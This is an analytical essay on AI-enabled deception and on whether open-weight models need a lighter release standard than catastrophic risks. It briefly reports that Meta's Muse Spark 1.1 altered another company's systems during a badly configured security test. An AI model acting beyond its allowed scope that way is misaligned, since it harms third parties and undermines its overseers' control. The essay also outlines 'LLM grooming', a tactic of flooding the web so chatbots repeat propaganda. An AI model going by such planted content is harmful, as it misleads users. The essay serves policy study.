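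| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

The 70% and 71% figures overstate the harm, because an answer counted as repeating a claim even if it warned the reader. One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation, while Mistral answered yes. A better measure of harm is the share of all 128 answers that presented a claim as true, which was about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Mistral's answers also varied when the researchers asked about Volnoye eight times, from finding no evidence of the capture to treating it as settled fact.

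The table compares only two models, so it can't show what effect openness has. The models also differ in developer, training and the way they search, and any of these could explain why Claude added more warnings. Claude is closed, and the Mistral Large model tested in 2026 was probably open-weight. The summary of results gives no version number for it, but Mistral published the weights of Large 2 and Large 3 after keeping the first Mistral Large closed in 2024. Someone who ran Mistral's model at home without a search tool would probably get no account of a battle in July 2026, because the training data would be too old.

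The results also don't apply to chatbot answers in general, because the researchers chose subjects where they expected trouble. Odessa Journal describes a study in which about 18% of chatbot answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. The share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for questions worded to invite propaganda. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state-linked media among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. In a 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, 2% of American adults said they often got news from chatbots and 7% said they sometimes did.

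Dougan has said he aims to fill the web with pro-Russian articles for chatbots to absorb, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that it works. In this small study, chatbots seemed to cite Kremlin-linked sites because they lacked better sources (a "data void"), not because propagandists had published so much. Where there is no competing account, a single article or press release may be enough, as with Volnoye. A cheap model would be more useful for creating many data voids at once, for instance by inventing a different story about each of a thousand villages.

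A web service's owner can intervene without refusing users by excluding certain sites from searches. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claims, and 34 answers were too few to detect a modest difference. Other sites may have carried the same stories.

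AI features can also spread falsehoods that people wrote. StopFake's *Grok's automatic translation in X expands the reach of disinformation* covers Russian information manipulation from April to June 2026, when Hungary's Péter Magyar was a main target around his country's election. As its title indicates, Grok's translation of posts on X helped false stories reach readers in other languages. The platform itself supplies the translation, so this automated distribution involves no swarm and no misuse of a model.

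### Doubt about what is real

Deception can harm even people who don't believe it. If one video in a hundred is fake and viewers can't tell which, they have little reason to doubt any particular video, but if ten are fake, they have some reason to doubt all of them, including the 90 real ones. This harm doesn't depend on how many people saw each fake, so counts of views and victims don't measure it.

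Politicians can exploit the doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of the crowd that greeted Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation gained support, but the tactic was largely ineffective when participants saw video. The experiments ended before convincing AI video became common, so the tactic may work better against video now.

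Good evidence of a general decline in trust is harder to find. Pew Research Center found that only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, but without an earlier figure this does not show a change. *Don't Panic Yet* suggests that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce people's trust in democracy. Closing off open models would do little to restore confidence in real recordings, because the doubt depends on people knowing that convincing fakes are possible, and closed models are enough to produce them.

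### What the missing model names do to estimates of marginal risk

None of these counts of misuse separates cases involving open models from those involving closed ones. The Wesleyan researchers found AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, which seldom reveal the software used. The detector that Lead Stories used rated one voice 99.1% likely to be AI-generated, but that score does not identify the model. The FBI relies on reports from victims, who know even less about which software was used.

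As a result, nobody can calculate the marginal risk of open models from them. Let *H* be the measured harm involving AI, *s* the share of it that involved open models, and *f* the fraction of that share that closed models, older tools or human labour would not have produced anyway. Then

harm added by open models = *H* × *s* × *f*.

The FBI's figure for *H* for American fraud in 2025 is $893 million. If open models accounted for 20% of it and a tenth of that share depended on them, they added about $18 million. If they accounted for 80% and half of that share depended on them, they added about $357 million. The data give no reason to prefer either estimate, and the FBI's figure is probably too low.

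A rise in harm soon after a major open release might suggest that the open model contributed. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 would not cause a wave of misinformation, and the following year they found no evidence that it had been used for large-scale voter persuasion. But ChatGPT had come out only a few months before LLaMA, so even a large increase in harm would have been hard to attribute to the open model.

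A more direct method would be to give the owners of closed models a random sample of flagged texts and ask them to search their records for matches. The matches would set a minimum for the closed share, and therefore an upper limit on *s*. The exact value of *s* would still be uncertain, because the remaining texts could have come from open models, from people or from closed models whose output somebody had edited.

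## Arguments and rules on a separate standard for low-severity harm

Developers and governments have to decide on releases without knowing how much deception open models add. Some people therefore favor two standards. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would test how much the model could help someone cause catastrophic harm, and withhold the weights if the danger was too great. The risk of fake local news or routine scam messages would not be a reason to withhold them, and platforms, banks and courts would deal with that misuse where it happened.

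Whether open and closed models should face the same tests is a separate question. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that they should, because publishing a model's weights does not make its ordinary use any safer. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a badly configured security test. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 had to face just because Meta plans to publish its weights. This argument concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so someone could accept all of it and still think that no developer should withhold a model over fake news.

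### The case for two standards

The argument has five premises, each of which contrasts deception with catastrophic uplift:

1. Models good enough for low-severity deception are already public, and nobody can recall them. For the most dangerous abilities, withholding a model can still buy time.
2. Distribution limits the harm from deceptive text more than writing does. For someone who wants to build a weapon, knowledge may be the missing part.
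3. The harm from low-severity deception is visible and correctable, so policymakers can learn from it. A catastrophe may leave no chance to apply the lesson.
4. Deceptive content looks like legitimate writing, so safeguards in the model catch little of it. Requests about dangerous biology are easier to recognise.
5. Platforms, banks and courts can act between the model and the victim. Fewer people stand between a weapon-maker and an attack, and one failure may be enough.

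If all five hold, withholding a model sacrifices the benefits of openness for a very small reduction in deception.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it stopped treating persuasion as a risk that could hold up a release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest procedure for abilities that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, and the company must be able to measure the ability that could cause it. The harm must also be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. And its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

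OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Low-severity deception plainly fails the severity criterion and usually fails the remedy criterion. Whether it meets the novelty criterion is less clear, because that criterion includes cost. In the earlier example, full automation cut the cost of ten million posts from $3.65 million with human writers to under $1,000, which is arguably new.

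AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a broader case for relying on downstream defences. It concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but would permit them by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. Its examples of downstream defences are banks blocking transactions, platforms moderating content, and suppliers of synthetic DNA controlling who gets it. The DNA example shows that the article would apply the same default to catastrophic risks, but the test favours leniency more strongly for deception, because more of the cheaper measures exist there.

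### Where the premises could fail

There is good evidence that public models are already adequate for short text, since two small open models persuaded people about as well as the leading closed models of early 2024. The evidence is weaker for abilities that are still improving. An open model that could run thousands of believable personas for months, as in the swarm argument, might let operators do much more than they can now.

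The availability of similar models also can't justify a lower standard by itself. GLM-5.3 can already build complete cyberattacks, so the same reasoning would excuse releasing any hacking model that was only slightly better. The argument for leniency holds only if the harm is tolerable as well as already possible.

The campaigns support the claim about distribution, at least for posts from fake accounts. The claim is weaker for scams, which depend on conversation, and for articles that must get past an editor. Other harms have bottlenecks too. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its main risk category partly because a builder would need fissile material and classified expertise. It still kept them in its framework as a subject for research, presumably because the harm was too large to ignore despite the bottleneck, but it removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

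Some deception is easier to notice than other kinds, since victims of fraud usually discover their loss but readers of slanted news may not realize they were misled. Discovering a harm also helps only if someone can act on it. If a government finds in 2028 that an open model has doubled the volume of fake news, it can't recall the model, so it must act through platforms and publishers or hold back later models. The claim that the harm is correctable therefore depends on effective downstream defences.

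The contrast between low-severity and catastrophic harm is clearer here. Özcan and colleagues warn that without systematic tracking, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

The argument that safeguards catch little is true of single innocent-looking requests. It is less true of notorious claims, which some closed models usually weaken or refuse, and of behaviour over weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their cases by examining what accounts did. Developers who release a model openly lose this evidence as well as the refusals. That loss affects investigators more than readers, since many of the campaigns went ahead anyway.

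Downstream defences also differ by place. A French court can act against a French advertising agency that runs fake news sites, but no Western court can do much about an operator in Moscow. A platform may moderate English content carefully and Swahili content hardly at all.

Catastrophic misuse has downstream defences too. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, recommends more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. The more important difference is how much harm can result when a defence partly fails. Platforms that remove 95% of ten million fake posts before anyone reads them prevent most of the harm, but if DNA suppliers stop 95 of 100 dangerous orders, the other five could still lead to an epidemic. This is probably the best reason for treating the two kinds of misuse differently, and it holds even if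 open models make both easier by the same percentage.

### The case for one standard

The definitions behind the strict standard tend to leave out the combined harm of many small incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, covers severe harm such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Americans reported losing $893 million to fraud involving AI in 2025, spread across more than 20,000 separate complaints. Even if the total had been ten times larger, an ordinary scam would have been far below the threshold.

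Harm spread thinly over many people is also slow to provoke a response. People rarely hire a lawyer over $35. If a town's residents gradually stop trusting local news, the damage has no clear date, and there is probably no earlier measurement of trust to compare with. By the time researchers can show a decline, the models that contributed to it may be several generations old and on millions of computers. Anyone who proposes correcting this harm later has to explain who will notice it.

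The strongest objection is that mild deception can become severe without any change in the model. A developer can't know at release whether a false story about polling stations will reach 40 people or four million, and the text and the ability that produced it are the same either way. Mass persuasion might also improve suddenly if a new model proved much better than people at changing minds in ordinary life.

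The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's decision on broader grounds. Writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he said that the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best features of the first version and that other laboratories should have copied it. He also thinks it is hopeless to defend only against dangers that someone can describe in detail in advance. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe was more neutral, and suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now handle persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

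Mowshowitz's objection makes a clearer case for measuring how persuasive models are than for blocking releases because of it. A developer could test every model's ability to persuade, publish the results, and reconsider the lower standard if scores jumped. These tests would cost little compared with training the model. They would not help with deception that depends on volume, because a model can write thousands of dull articles without being unusually persuasive.

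Victims are also unevenly spread. Much of the harm may fall on the people with the weakest protection, such as speakers of languages that platforms barely moderate, while software companies elsewhere benefit from cheaper models. An advocate of leniency could answer that those same people benefit from open models in their own languages. Nobody has measured either the harms or the benefits.

Finally, a developer can't release model weights for one purpose only. The same weights that can generate a fake news story may also help with a laboratory problem. Filtering the training data can separate these capabilities to some extent. Without that separation, the decision to release the weights will usually depend on their most dangerous use.

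This last point supports a single standard less than it first appears to. If a model fails the test for catastrophic uplift, the developer should withhold it regardless of its effect on fake news. If it passes, the risk of low-severity deception alone must outweigh all the benefits of release to justify withholding it. A single strict standard would therefore change the outcome mainly for models that nobody considers catastrophic, including the small ones that propagandists seem to use.

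### An invented example of expected harm

A rough calculation, using invented numbers, can show how much the two kinds of harm differ in size and what would make them equal.

Suppose that operators produce ten million deceptive items a year without open models, that each item has 20 readers, and that one reader in 1,000 loses $10. That makes 200 million readings and 200,000 losses, which total $2 million. If open models increase this total by 5%, they add $100,000 in losses a year.

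Now suppose that the same release raises the yearly chance of a disaster costing a trillion dollars by one in 100,000. The expected harm is

$1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $10 million a year,

or 100 times as much. The two become equal if one reader in 50 loses money and openness adds 25%.

| | Mild assumptions | Assumptions that match the disaster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings a year | 200 million | 200 million |
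| Readers who lose $10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Total loss without open models | $2 million | $40 million |
| Increase due to open models | 5% | 25% |
| Loss that open models add | $100,000 | $10 million |

One reader in 50 is a high rate for people who only see a message. But the example would also balance with ten times as many items, five times the loss per victim and an increase of 10%. None of these changes is absurd, and the average reported loss in the FBI's figures is far above $10.

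The estimate for disaster is even less certain. If the release raised the chance of disaster by one in ten million instead of one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $100,000, the same as the mild estimate for deception. Researchers could survey readers to measure how many lose money, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a model raises the risk of a disaster that has never happened by one in 100,000 or one in ten million.

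People draw opposite conclusions from this. AI Frontiers argues that low-confidence risk estimates should count for less and that restrictions need a minimum level of evidence. Özcan and colleagues think that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake, since the evidence might be the disaster itself. Their view is more persuasive for irreversible harm, while AI Frontiers' view is more persuasive for harm that shows up in complaints and can be reduced later. Both sides could therefore accept two standards of proof, even if they disagreed about where to apply the stricter one.

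Expected value leaves out several other things. It treats a $10 loss to each of 10,000 people as equal to a $100,000 loss to one person. It omits votes cast because of a lie and the doubt that fakes create about genuine recordings. It also gives no extra weight to losses that a society can't recover from. If a release brought its users $20 million a year in benefits, it would pass this test despite the $10 million in expected harm from a disaster. Many people would still refuse the gamble, because a society can absorb a small loss every year more easily than an irrecoverable one. A strict standard for catastrophe depends on that judgement as well as on expected value.

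### Where current rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act sets lighter duties for open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation required of others, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

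Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so its strictest tier includes some deception. But it describes this manipulation as targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, which leaves out a scam against one buyer or an article with 40 readers.

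The threshold also excludes the models that matter most for generating text cheaply. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Developers would therefore have no duty to assess the risk of manipulation from the models that CopyCop probably used.

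AI Frontiers objects to the threshold for the opposite reason, arguing that open developers who cross it face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply.

Another part of the Act regulates deceptive output directly and does not exempt open-source systems. Providers must make AI-generated content detectable by machines. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The publisher of a fake newspaper would probably ignore the disclosure rule or claim this exception.

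OpenAI's response to the European code shows how awkwardly manipulation fits a regime built around testing before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where the company calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI considers monitoring after deployment a better answer to influence operations than testing beforehand. When it published the governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said its *Preparedness Framework*, which excludes persuasion, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

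That approach is reasonable for ChatGPT, where OpenAI has caught many campaigns, but it doesn't work for an open model like gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't monitor private copies. Özcan and colleagues report that the code deals with this by encouraging open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models. But safeguards before release are the measure OpenAI expects to help least against manipulation.

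The *Preparedness Framework* takes openness into account for the dangers it still tracks. Publishing a model's weights can trigger a new assessment, and OpenAI lists fine-tuning as one way to test a model whose weights it plans to release. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had complained on X that the 2025 version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models in general.

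Google DeepMind kept manipulation within its main safety policy. In September 2025 it added a threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold concerns what happens during people's interactions with the model, so it could cover a dangerously persuasive chatbot but would probably not cover a model that wrote 400 ordinary fake articles a day. Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise reserve their red line for large-scale manipulation.

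American policy has selected AI models for review by the type of risk they pose and, at least for a time, by whether they are open. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the tests would measure hacking ability. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials defined a covered model as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for lower-cost open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy.

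The exemption may not have lasted long. Nine days after the White House meeting with AI companies, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September, so outsiders could not check its wording.

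The change hardly matters for deceptive content, because a review of hacking ability would not cover fake news whether the model was open or closed. The United States has in effect adopted a separate standard for deception by leaving it out, without having to defend the five premises.

China's priorities are nearly the reverse. Özcan and colleagues describe rules from 2023 that apply to open and closed models alike and focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous abilities in advanced systems. The rules also serve censorship, so other governments can't simply borrow them as a defence against deception.

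### Defences that work whoever holds the weights

An operator needs accounts whether the text comes from an open model, a closed model or human writers. Checks on new accounts therefore raise the cost of a campaign without giving the operator a reason to switch models. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account past a platform's phone verification. The average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan.

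The effect depends on how quickly platforms remove the accounts. If a campaign of ten million posts loses each account after ten posts, it needs a million accounts, which would cost $260,000 at the American price and $4.9 million at the Japanese one. In the earlier example, a closed model's owner could add only $67,000 to the cost of the same campaign before the operator moved to an open model, but moving to an open model doesn't avoid the cost of accounts.

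The comparison is only illustrative, since a bulk buyer might get a discount or steal old accounts instead. Strict identity checks also harm dissidents and abused spouses, who have good reasons to post under false names. Phone checks are a compromise because they make it expensive to open a thousand accounts but not to open one.

Platforms can also limit how fast content spreads. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and soon reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70%. That figure is the company's own and includes true messages as well as false ones. It still shows that a small obstacle to distribution can greatly reduce volume without the platform judging what each message says.

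Limits on coordinated posting are narrower and target groups of accounts that act together, like the ones that platforms removed from the Takaichi campaign. A swarm of varied personas that act slowly would be harder to catch, and platforms have little commercial reason to look hard for accounts that keep other users engaged.

Labels are less promising for text. Users of open models can leave out hidden watermarks, and visible labels did not make chatbots less persuasive. If honest publishers label their AI content and fraudsters don't, readers might take the lack of a label as a sign that the content is genuine.

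Provenance systems instead mark authentic media. A camera or publisher attaches a signed record of where a picture came from, which viewers can check later. Signing does not require cooperation from people who make fakes. OpenAI is on the steering committee of C2PA, the main industry group for such records. AI Frontiers reported in August 2026 that new laws in the EU and California require AI companies, and eventually camera makers, to sign their output.

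A provenance signature can show where a photograph came from, but not that its caption is true. Much election deception uses real footage from another event, which would carry a valid signature if the camera had added one. Screenshots lose the signature, and a fake newspaper can sign its articles as easily as a real one. Signatures should help most with disputed recordings of politicians, and very little with rewritten local news.

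The evidence is more encouraging for fraud. In March 2022, Singapore set up a registry for organisations that send text messages under a name rather than a number, to stop scammers from posing as banks. Its government reported that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Other measures began in the same period, so the registry may not explain the whole fall. Scam reports overall still rose that year as criminals used other channels. Banks can act against scams on any channel by delaying unusual transfers or checking that an account belongs to the person the customer means to pay. These controls work equally well whether a person or an AI model wrote the message, but they inconvenience honest customers.

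Rules for sites that host models come closest to controlling the weights themselves. MacCarthy argues that a ban on a dangerous open model could be enforced, contrary to the common view, because most people get weights from Hugging Face or run models through companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would push the model to the fringes of the internet, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it. Determined misusers might still find it, but they also find illegal weapons, and MacCarthy does not think that makes weapons laws pointless.

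The survey of uncensored models gives some support to hosting rules, since most downloads came from a few accounts, and removing those accounts' models might deter casual users. But the original LLaMA spread without any hosting site's help, and a fake-news operator needs to find a working copy only once. Hosting rules also can't stop an operator from using an unaltered model. They make more sense for models tuned to produce intimate images of a particular person, because the file's description makes the purpose plain and removing even one copy may spare someone harm.
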